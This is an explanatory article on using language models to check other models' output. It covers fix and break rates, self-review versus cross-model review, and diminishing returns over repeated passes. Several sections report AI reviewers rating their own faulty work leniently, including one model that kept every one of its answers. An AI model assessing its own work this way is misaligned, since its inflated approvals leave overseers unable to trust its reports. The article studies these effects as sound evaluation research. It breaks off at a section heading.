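# Using AI to check AI: when review and rewriting by language models fix errors, and when they cannot

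## What is an AI check, and how is its benefit measured?

An AI check is the use of a language model to examine something that a language model has written. Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer a written request (the prompt) with text such as an essay, a diagnosis or a computer program. They make mistakes, and they now write more than people have time to read, so people also use models to check what they write. For example, a programmer asks one coding assistant to review another's changes, or a student pastes an answer back into the chat and asks whether it is right. The model that writes the first version, or draft, is the generator. The model that examines the draft is the reviewer, and it may well be the same model. A pass is one complete round of examination, with or without rewriting.

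Much of the research on AI checks uses the term "self-correction". The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: a model writes a response, a model gives feedback on it, and a model uses the feedback to refine the response. Some systems skip the feedback and prompt a model directly for a better version.

### What the reviewer does, and which model it is

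The mildest check only lists the errors the reviewer finds and leaves the draft unchanged. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and scored each reviewer by how many it found and how many of its reports matched no planted error. A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error.

A reviewer can also give only a verdict, approve or reject. A verdict doesn't change the draft's accuracy until somebody acts on a rejection, so *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) scores verdicts separately, by wrong approvals and wrong rejections. When a reviewer rewrites, it returns a final answer that replaces the draft. A rewrite can do direct harm by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and the user may never see the correct draft.

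In choosing, a selector (a rule or a model) picks one of two or more independently generated answers without changing any of them. The best-known selector is self-consistency, a majority vote among several answers from one model. Kamoi and colleagues do not count it as self-correction, because it doesn't refine any answer, but they insist on it as a baseline that any reviewing scheme should beat.

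In self-review, the model that wrote the draft checks it, often in the same conversation, with everything it has already said still in its context. In fresh-session review, the reviewer works in a new conversation without the earlier one, but it is usually the same model, with the same training and the same gaps. In cross-model review, a different model checks the draft.

AI checks also differ in whether the reviewer sees the original request or only the draft. In Song's experiment, the same-conversation reviewer saw the request and the fresh-session reviewer did not, so, as Song points out, the two conditions differ in both the session and access to the request. The scores call for caution because Song discarded one run of uncertain origin and could not verify the remaining same-model records. The experiment's categories of review conditions are therefore more useful than its ranking of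 them.

### Finding an error and correcting it

Psychologists who study how people revise their work distinguish error detection (noticing that something is wrong) from error correction (producing something better). *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, which can be much better at one than the other.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested review on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The generator, a small Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first solved 52 of them correctly. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and the generator revised each rejected solution once. When the generator acted as its own reviewer, it rejected 41 of its 48 wrong solutions. After revision, 9 of those were right, 23 had a different wrong answer,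 and 9 were unchanged. It also rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions. It returned the correct answer again in 15 of those cases, but in the other 3 it followed the critique and got the problem wrong. Self-review therefore raised the number of correct solutions from 52 to 58.

A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer wrong solutions (27) but rejected only one correct one. It repaired 12, broke none and ended at 64. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance on 100 problems, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so this is a pilot. It does clearly show that a high detection rate guarantees little, because a reviewer that rejects 59 of 100 solutions may catch many wrong ones without locating their errors.

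The fix rate, the share of wrong drafts that a pass makes right, equals the chance of flagging a wrong draft times the chance of then repairing it. In Tanveer's self-review, that is 41/48 × 9/41, or about 19%. The break rate, the share of right drafts that a pass makes wrong, equals the chance of flagging a right draft times the chance that the revision then makes it wrong. In the same self-review, that is 18/52 × 3/18, or about 6%. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) breaks down both rates in the same way for a system that inserts reference values into flagged claims.

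Much of the harm from AI checks starts with false alarms, in which the checker criticises something correct. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, self-review by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. False alarms caused 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong.

### The arithmetic of one pass

Write a for the draft accuracy (the share of drafts that are right), f for the fix rate and b for the break rate. After one pass, the right answers are the right drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the pass repaired:

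accuracy after one pass = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of this formula, with different names for the rates. The formula follows from counting, so it holds exactly for any set of drafts when the rates are measured on that set. The pass helps only if the gain from fixing wrong drafts, (1 − a)f, exceeds the loss from breaking correct ones, ab, which is equivalent to a < f/(f + b).

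Take a reviewer that fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks only 5% of right ones. That sounds like a good reviewer. Its threshold is 0.30/0.35, about 0.857. Here is what it does to 2,000 drafts:

| Draft accuracy | Right drafts broken | Wrong drafts fixed | Accuracy after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 300 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 180 | 0.755 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 60 | 0.885 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 30 | about 0.918 |

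So the same reviewer helps a weak writer and harms a strong one. At 0.95 there are 1,900 right drafts to spoil and only 100 wrong ones to repair. (The fraction f/(f + b) is also the level that accuracy approaches over many passes if the rates stay constant, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived.)

The condition also means that f/b must exceed a/(1 − a), which is 3 at a draft accuracy of 0.75, 9 at 0.90 and 19 at 0.95. Reitich notes that at 0.95, a break rate above 1/19, a little over 5%, makes a net gain impossible whatever the fix rate, because no reviewer can fix more than all of the wrong drafts.

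Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested five models against this bar on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law. After each model had answered, a prompt told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. All five models lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points, including two that showed a real ability to tell their wrong answers from their right ones, changing the wrong ones four to six times as readily. Unexplained disagreement is a harsher prompt than an ordinary request for review, so the size of the losses may not carry over to ordinary reviews, but the same bar applies to them.

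The fix and break rates in the table are plausible. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a fix rate of 40.8% and a break rate of 7.5% under one procedure, and rates of 47.1% and 4.5% under another. The corresponding thresholds are about 0.84 and 0.91.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studies self-review in 29 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B started with 17.4% of its answers correct. It fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. On reading-comprehension questions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because it had started at 89.3%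 and so had few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break.

Neither rate is a fixed property of a model. In the 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues had Llama3-8B reconsider its answers under three instructions. When the prompt only repeated the question, the model fixed 29.3% of wrong answers and broke 9.1% of right ones, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt to look for errors raised the fix rate to 48.7% and the break rate to 32.2%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%. Asking for a tougher review therefore mostly produces more changes, both good and bad. The rates also depend on the drafts, so the table simplifies by holding f and b constant from row to row. The few errors a strong generator makes are probably harder to fix than the many a weak one makes.

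A before-and-after score is a poor record of what a reviewer did because it gives only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number broken. Reitich reworked a published test in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after self-review. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so the model could have broken 8 correct answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9.

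### Better than what?

Most studies compare the reviewed answer with the draft. The gain over the generator is the accuracy after review minus the generator's accuracy alone. When the reviewer is a different and stronger model, this gain can be large simply because the reviewer is better at answering the questions. Suppose the generator is right on 60% of questions, the reviewer alone would be right on 85%, and the reviewed answers are right on 80%. The gain over the generator is 20 points, but giving the questions directly to the reviewer, without a draft, would have scored 5 points higher.

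In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) therefore add a second measure, the gain over the stronger model, and calculate both measures for 48 pairs of models. The new measure is accuracy after review minus the accuracy of whichever model does better alone. In the example it is −5. When the reviewer is the stronger model, the two gains differ by the capability gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the models when each works alone (in the example, 20 = 25 − 5). When the reviewer is the weaker model, the two gains are the same because the generator is the stronger model. Only a positive gain over the stronger model shows that the pair was more accurate than either model alone.

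In a related experiment by Reitich, Mistral, an open-weight model, solved 34.6% of 500 arithmetic problems alone and 85.2% after reading worked solutions by Llama 3.2. That is a rise of more than 50 points, but Llama 3.2 alone solved 83.8%, so using both models added only 1.4 points over using Llama 3.2 by itself.

Differences in compute raise a similar problem. A reviewed answer takes at least two model calls, one to write and one to review, while the draft alone takes one. The compute used for the review could instead produce another independent answer and run a selector to choose between the two. The compute for a longer series of reviews could produce more answers for a majority vote. Kamoi and colleagues require any claim that self-correction beats other methods to include a comparison with strong alternatives that use similar compute, and they found that many studies had skipped this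 comparison. The number of calls is itself a rough measure, because a reviewer has to read the whole draft and a large model uses more compute per word than a small one. Zhang and Shrestha therefore multiply the size of each model by the amount of text it reads and writes.

A fair test also needs a first draft written from a reasonable prompt. Kamoi and colleagues found well-known studies that reported success after giving the generator a needlessly poor one. In some studies of harmful language, for instance, researchers told only the reviewer to avoid such language, then counted the improvement as self-correction. Adding a sentence to the first prompt might have achieved the same improvement without a review.

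### Four kinds of error

Some errors are slips that a careful second reading can catch, because the prompt and the draft contain everything needed to find them. For example, an invoice total may not match the sum of its lines, or a summary may give a different date from the one in the attached letter.

Other errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge. If training left a model with the wrong dose for a drug, a fresh session of that model has the same wrong dose. A different model or a reference book may have the right one.

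A draft can also be wrong because the prompt lacks necessary information. Suppose someone asks how much tax they owe but doesn't mention the country. The right answer depends on a fact that no model has, however capable, and a reviewer given the same prompt doesn't have it either. The check needs outside evidence, meaning information that was in neither the draft nor the original prompt, such as the user's reply to a question.

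Misread requests are the hardest errors to see from the draft alone, because the draft may be a flawless answer to a different question. For example, a user might want a report cut to one page for a board meeting and get an excellent one-page abstract for specialists. A reviewer that never saw the request can't tell that the abstract is for the wrong readers. A reviewer that saw the request can catch the mistake if the wording rules out the wrong reading, but if the wording allows both readings, the reviewer may well choose the same wrong one.

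A model can fix some errors by rereading its own draft, without outside information, when the problem already contains what it needs. Llama-3.1-8B gained its 25.5 points this way, after failing to use that information in its first attempt. Tao and colleagues argue that rereading without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer, which is plainly true when input is missing but does not hold for all errors.

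The fix rate in the formula is an average over these kinds of error, weighted by how common each is among the wrong drafts. If half the wrong drafts contain slips that the reviewer fixes 60% of the time, and the other half lack an input that the reviewer cannot supply, the overall fix rate is 30%, as in the table above. Even if the reviewer fixed every slip, the overall rate would be only 50%.

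## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

Self-review works well on problems whose answers are easy to check, but on many others it changes little or slightly lowers accuracy. The research is hard to interpret, partly because the first results, in 2023, looked much better than they were, and partly because a model could catch some of the mistakes it misses but cannot detect many others.

### The hopes of 2023

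Two methods made self-review popular. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, criticises it, uses the criticism to revise it, and repeats. In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), a model that has failed at a task writes a note about what went wrong and uses that note on its next attempt. Both teams reported clear gains.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then looked at what had ended the revising in such experiments. In several of them, including Reflexion's question-answering test, it was the answer key. Once an answer matched the key the revising stopped, so no right answer could be lost. That sets the break rate to zero, and with a break rate of zero even random guessing at multiple-choice questions would raise the score. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review with the key and without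 it:

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the key | Reviewed once without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

All the gains disappeared. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on the common-sense questions is probably related to the wrong options, which tend to look somewhat relevant. Asking the model to look for problems in its first answer may be enough to push it towards one of those options.

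Self-Refine had a different flaw, a weak first prompt. On one of its tasks, writing text that contains a given set of words, Madaan and colleagues reported that the score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after seven model calls. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding self-review lowered the score to 75.1.

Self-review can fail because models can't find their errors or because they can't fix them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these two abilities separately. The team collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, each with the first wrong step marked. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where that step was, but the best model, GPT-4, got it right in only 52.9% of cases.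 The team then gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake and had it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, it reached the right answer in 18% to 44% of the cases it had got wrong, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random.

So knowing the location helps a lot. The "can correct them" of the title is generous, though, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle. The first half of the experiment was also only partly a test of self-review, because four of the five models were looking for PaLM 2's mistakes and not their own. (PaLM 2 itself located about a quarter of them at best.)

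By 2024, Kamoi and colleagues had found no study showing that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks under fair conditions. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. When asked to name some politicians born in New York, for example, a model can check each name separately. They also concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training, often on more than 100,000 examples.

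### Noticing errors without gaining from it

Tao and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of self-review, using the same procedure for people and models. Each answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The first task had 709 multiple-choice mathematics items, each asking which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer. The second had 250 questions about the order of events, and the third asked for a rating from 1 to 10 to match each of 908 film reviews. The table shows the results when people and models revised their own answers. For the ratings, it gives the mean squared error, so a higher number means worse ratings.

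| | Mathematics, % right | Order of events, % right | Film ratings, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 | 1.79 → 1.94 |
| People (average) | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 | 2.43 → 2.00 |

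On the first two tasks the models' scores barely changed. To test whether seeing the earlier answer made a difference, Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again from scratch, and ran both versions ten times. On the mathematics items the two versions were statistically indistinguishable for four models, and Claude did slightly worse when it saw its earlier answer. They write that review did not significantly beat a fresh attempt in any setting, but their results show that it did once, when Claude rose from 53.0% to 54.8% on the order of events. Two newer models did no better in a smaller test on the mathematics items. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

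The models could distinguish their wrong mathematics answers from their right ones to some extent, changing wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often. That ratio can still be too low to improve accuracy. A model that gets 80% right has four right answers for every wrong one, so it must correct wrong answers at no less than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones, or its accuracy falls. Because only one option is correct, every change to a right answer does damage, while a change to a wrong answer helps only if the new answer is correct. If that happens one time in three, the model must change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to break even (4 divided by 1/3). At 95% right, the ratio would have to be 57.

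Tao and colleagues then removed the need for detection by telling each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct option. A model that drops its rejected answer and guesses among the other three would succeed 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 41.3% of the time, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral only 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. A model can do worse than chance by repeating the rejected answer or choosing another wrong one that attracts it. The comparison is a little harsh, because the questions a model gets wrong are the ones whose wrong options attract it, and getting a third of them right may take some skill. Still, each of these models failed to correct most of the answers it had been told were wrong.

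Accuracy still rose by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided review. Much of the gain came from telling the models when an answer was right, because they then kept it at least 97% of the time.

The film ratings got worse for every model, partly because of how the prompt was worded. It presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which encourages disagreement. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only where the model could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often, and the ratings still got worse, but by less.

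The paper describes these losses as negative "information gain", and this needs some care. It defines the gain as a conditional mutual information, I(y*; ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁), which is the amount that the second answer ŷ₂ reveals about the correct answer y* to somebody who already knows the question x and the first answer ŷ₁. That quantity can't be negative, since one can always ignore a useless second answer. The negative values belong to the estimate that Tao and colleagues calculate in its place, a change in cross-entropy:

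estimated gain = log₂(p₂ / p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of repeated runs that give the correct answer before and after review. If 8 of 10 runs are correct before review and 6 of 10 are correct after, the estimate is log₂(0.75), or about −0.42 bits. For the ratings, they use half the logarithm of the ratio of the two errors, which gives about −0.18 bits for Claude. They acknowledge that this only re-expresses accuracy and squared error on a common scale, so a negative value means only that the answers got worse.

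The comparison with humans is limited. The annotators were crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, about 10 to 15 per task, and were not experts in what they judged. Their film ratings had the most room to improve, and even after revision the average person's ratings were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. The mathematics result is harder to attribute to a low starting point, because people started level with Claude and gained five points, while Claude lost one. People also tended to improve answers that models had written.

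### Where self-review works

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected self-review to work well. The clearest example was satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to make a long formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Self-review raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. It turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On a hard reasoning benchmark, the average gain also tended to be larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Two other language models judged how verifiable each subtask was.

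The gains from review were smaller on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference that could be chance. It lost more than three quarters of its original right answers and gained slightly more new ones than it lost, so it seems to have been answering again more than correcting mistakes. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

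These results refute the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves without help, but they don't show that review is the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared two or three model calls with a single call, not with several independent attempts. On a satisfiability puzzle, a model could also make several attempts and check each one.

Zhang's survey of 29 models found that the effect of self-review depended heavily on the task. Self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. One Qwen model's accuracy on the cause-and-correlation questions rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang's procedures differed between models, so the counts are a rough guide.

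A model may also find its errors more easily if it writes its reasoning in a form that is easier to search. In the method of Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the model writes one self-contained step at a time. If it judges the final answer wrong, it names the first faulty step, and the program deletes everything from that step onwards and has the model continue from what remains. Everything depends on cutting early enough. Restarting from text that was free of errors led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from text that still contained one. With separate steps, between 36% and 90% of the cuts came early enough, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when the reasoning was continuous prose. (Samanta and colleagues took the majority view of three Claude models as the true location of each error,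 so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than as absolute rates.)

When an answer key told the models which answers were wrong, the method achieved what the paper calls a self-correction lift of 15% to 31%. Without the key, it corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of right ones wrong. By the formula for one pass, a model with these average rates would lose accuracy if more than about 73% (10.8/14.7) of its first answers were right. The models flagged about three quarters of wrong answers, but also a quarter of right ones. Samanta and colleagues regard the models' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones as the main remaining obstacle.

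### Errors a model could catch but doesn't

A model that leaves an error in place may not know any better, or it may know better and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version a false statement, say that 1 + 1 is 3, stood in the user's message. In the other it stood at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the knowledge. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it like this:

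blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of them trivial, so it doesn't show that models could fix that share of their own errors if they saw them as somebody else's. Tsui also tested errors that models had made by themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest may well come from gaps in knowledge, which presenting the errors differently won't fix.

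Adding the single word "Wait" after a planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. That matters because tougher review prompts raise the break rate.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Ordinary models learn to converse from polished example answers, and the typical one contains no "Wait", "However" or other sign of a change of mind. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such signs. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether they were reading an error in a user's message or continuing from one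 in their own reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern seen with user messages made the models correct themselves more often, so the position of the text in the conversation seems to be part of the cause. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) tries to explain formally why writing a word would suppress a model's ability to detect that it is wrong.

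Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before giving a final answer, showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their written reasoning shows them going back to recheck earlier steps. Yet *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model has reached a first candidate answer, its later reflections mostly confirm that answer. Usually, less than 2% of these reflections turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

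The two findings are compatible if most of the useful backtracking happens before the first candidate answer, where *First Try Matters* does not count it. I would be wary of using either to measure how well a separate review works. But a reasoning model's draft has already been through something like a self-review, which leaves less for another review to find. Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest model in their tests gained least partly for this reason and partly because it had fewer errors to fix.

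### Leniency towards one's own work

Models also tend to rate their own writing above comparable writing from other sources, which is called self-preference. In an early study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could recognise its own texts, and this ability was associated with a preference for them. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation: models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and their own text is highly predictable. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so self-preference is not always a mistake.

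*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) held the work fixed and changed only where it appeared. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct each patch was, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. Models gave higher ratings in the conversation where they had written the patch, and most of the increase went to patches that did not work.

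Merely telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The layout of the conversation was not enough to cause leniency by itself either, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches no less accurately when they appeared in the place of its own earlier reply. Models were most lenient when they judged what they had actually just written. The score of 0.99 is far better than most of the error detection described above, probably partly because of the choice of problems, so the drop between conditions is more informative than the score itself.

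Zhang's records include an extreme case of a model approving its own answers. OLMo-3-7B had solved only 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When asked to keep or change its answers, it changed none of the 1,301 that went through this procedure. It explicitly kept 869, and the other 432 were kept by default.

### What a fresh session changes

If a model is lenient because of where the draft sits in the conversation, the obvious remedy is to review the draft in a new conversation. The draft then appears as someone else's text, without the reasoning that led to it. This removes one source of anchoring, the tendency to follow what one has just read, and gives the reviewer much less to read. But the reviewer may no longer have the original request, and its knowledge is the same as before.

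*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.6, using 30 pieces of work with five planted errors in each. It compared four kinds of review. The table gives averages per piece and the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of error reports that were correct.

| Review | Planted errors found, of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
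| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, draft and original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. The revised version supports only one of those claims, that a fresh-session review was better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, after correcting for multiple comparisons). Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over a fresh session that also saw the request falls just short of significance (p = 0.057). The results changed partly because the original analysis had relied on the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. Song also left out one same-session run of uncertain origin. With that run included, all three differences would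 still be significant.

The remaining comparison is also confounded by language, because the same-session reviews were in Korean, the fresh-session reviews were in English, and the scoring program compared both with a Korean list of errors. The errors were also planted, so the experiment leaves out mistakes a model makes because it doesn't know better, which are the ones a fresh session helps with least. The study supports only the modest advice that someone who has already had one review in the original conversation and wants another should probably start a new conversation.

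The paper's only evidence on errors that nobody planted is an anecdote about its own draft. Song had a fresh session review the draft, and it found 15 errors, including two places where numbers in the abstract contradicted the tables. It missed the wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 reference entries, which a later session found when instructed to concentrate on the references. A careful reader could find the contradictory numbers by comparing the abstract with the tables, but could not tell whether the names were correct by rereading the draft.

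## What do further rounds of review and rewriting add?

Further passes usually add less than the first one did, and some of them lower accuracy. Part of this is plain arithmetic. A second pass works on whatever the first one left, so if the fix rate f and the break rate b stay the same, the formula for one pass applies again to the new accuracy. Write aₜ for the accuracy after t passes. Then

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − b) + (1 − aₜ)f = f + (1 − f − b)aₜ

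Accuracy stops moving when a pass breaks as many drafts as it fixes, which happens at a* = f/(f + b). Subtracting a* from both sides and repeating the step t times gives

aₜ − a* = (1 − f − b)ᵗ (a₀ − a*)

so each pass multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − f − b.

The reviewer from the earlier table, with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, has an accuracy limit of 0.857 and a factor of 0.65. If draft accuracy starts at 0.50, three passes raise it to 0.625, then 0.706, then 0.759. The gains are 12.5, 8.1 and 5.3 points, each 65% of the one before, and the tenth pass adds about a quarter of a point. If draft accuracy starts at 0.95, every pass lowers it toward the same limit. At the limit, each pass still breaks about 4.3% of all drafts and fixes the same number, so individual answers keep changing while overall accuracy stays the same.

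### Why real returns fall faster

The errors left after a pass are harder to fix than the earlier ones, because the reviewer has already fixed those it is good at fixing. The calculation does not account for this increase in difficulty.

In the earlier example, the reviewer fixes 60% of slips, but half the wrong drafts lack an input that it cannot supply. The first pass therefore fixes 30% of the wrong drafts. Slips then make up only a third of the drafts that are still wrong, so the fix rate drops to 20% on the second pass and about 15% on the third. The middle column of the table shows the result.

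| Passes | Constant rates | Half the errors unfixable | Half unfixable, and broken drafts stay broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.684 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.622 |

The middle column also assumes that when the reviewer breaks a correct draft, it can repair the damage later like any ordinary error. That is optimistic, since the reviewer has just judged the new version better. In the last column, the reviewer never repairs such damage, and accuracy peaks after two passes and then falls. Real reviewers probably lie somewhere between these two columns. All three columns are the same after one pass, so measuring a single pass cannot show which one a given reviewer will follow.

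### Measured curves

The rule for stopping a review loop limits what its results can show. If the loop stops as soon as a reviewer approves the work, and approved work counts as a success from then on, the measured success rate cannot fall in later rounds, even if the reviewer approves work that contains errors.

*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) measured how the share of approved edits rose with repeated attempts by an image-editing agent, using ten kinds of task with 200 images each. One instance of Gemini turned an instruction, such as blurring the smallest object, into a plan, which ordinary image software carried out. A second instance compared the images before and after the edit. If it judged that the edit had failed, it explained why and the planner tried again, up to five attempts in all. Neither instance was given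 a correct answer. The share of approved edits was about 62% after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five.

The second attempt therefore rescued 21% of the failures it faced and the third 17%, but the fourth and fifth only about 8% each. At a steady 21% the agent would have reached 85%. Dixit found a likely reason in the records: after a failure, the planner often just reworded its old plan. (Dixit also puts the share of failures that the agent eventually corrected at 25% to 33%, which doesn't match the curve. Going from 62% to 79% means correcting 17 of every 38 failures, or 45%.)

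*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling system that also relied on a model's approval. One model replied to simulated clients, and a judge model checked each reply against a rubric that clinicians use to assess motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that avoids pushing the client. The judge either allowed the reply or sent it back with comments. Without revision, 69.0% of conversations met the team's quality threshold. This rose to 77.3% with one revision, 83.9% with up to two, 86.7% with up to three and 87.8% with up to four. Here the first two rounds were about equally effective, each bringing between a quarter and a third of the remaining conversations up to standard, while the fourth did so for less than a tenth. Kim and colleagues conclude that one revision captures most of the benefit, but in their figures it accounts for less than half of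 the 18.8-point gain.

There was no correct answer to compare the replies with, and the judge that asked for the changes also scored the results, so a clinician on the team compared 48 replies before and after revision. Revision clearly improved 30, left 8 much the same and made 10 worse. In some of those 10, it replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which left the client less room to talk, and the rubric scores do not reflect that loss.

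In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the number of revisions in advance, so scores could fall with further revisions. They trained a small model to revise "skills", short written instructions for an agent that uses software tools. For each revision, the model read records of the agent's attempts at training tasks, which a program had marked as successes or failures. The loop therefore used correct outcomes only on the training tasks, and the team measured scores on 150 separate tasks.

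The agent succeeded on 67.3% of the test tasks with the original skills, and on 70.7%, 76.6% and 75.3% after one, two and three revisions. The final drop amounts to about two tasks, too few to show that the third revision did harm, but that revision brought no improvement. The original skills were also a low starting point, because the agent succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks without any skill.

When Peng and colleagues used the same small model in the loop without this training, it failed to improve the skills, even though it had real test results to work from. Its revised skills scored 66.6%, slightly below the originals, and on a second benchmark they lowered the agent's success rate from 47.7% to 40.4%.

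### When the later rounds help most

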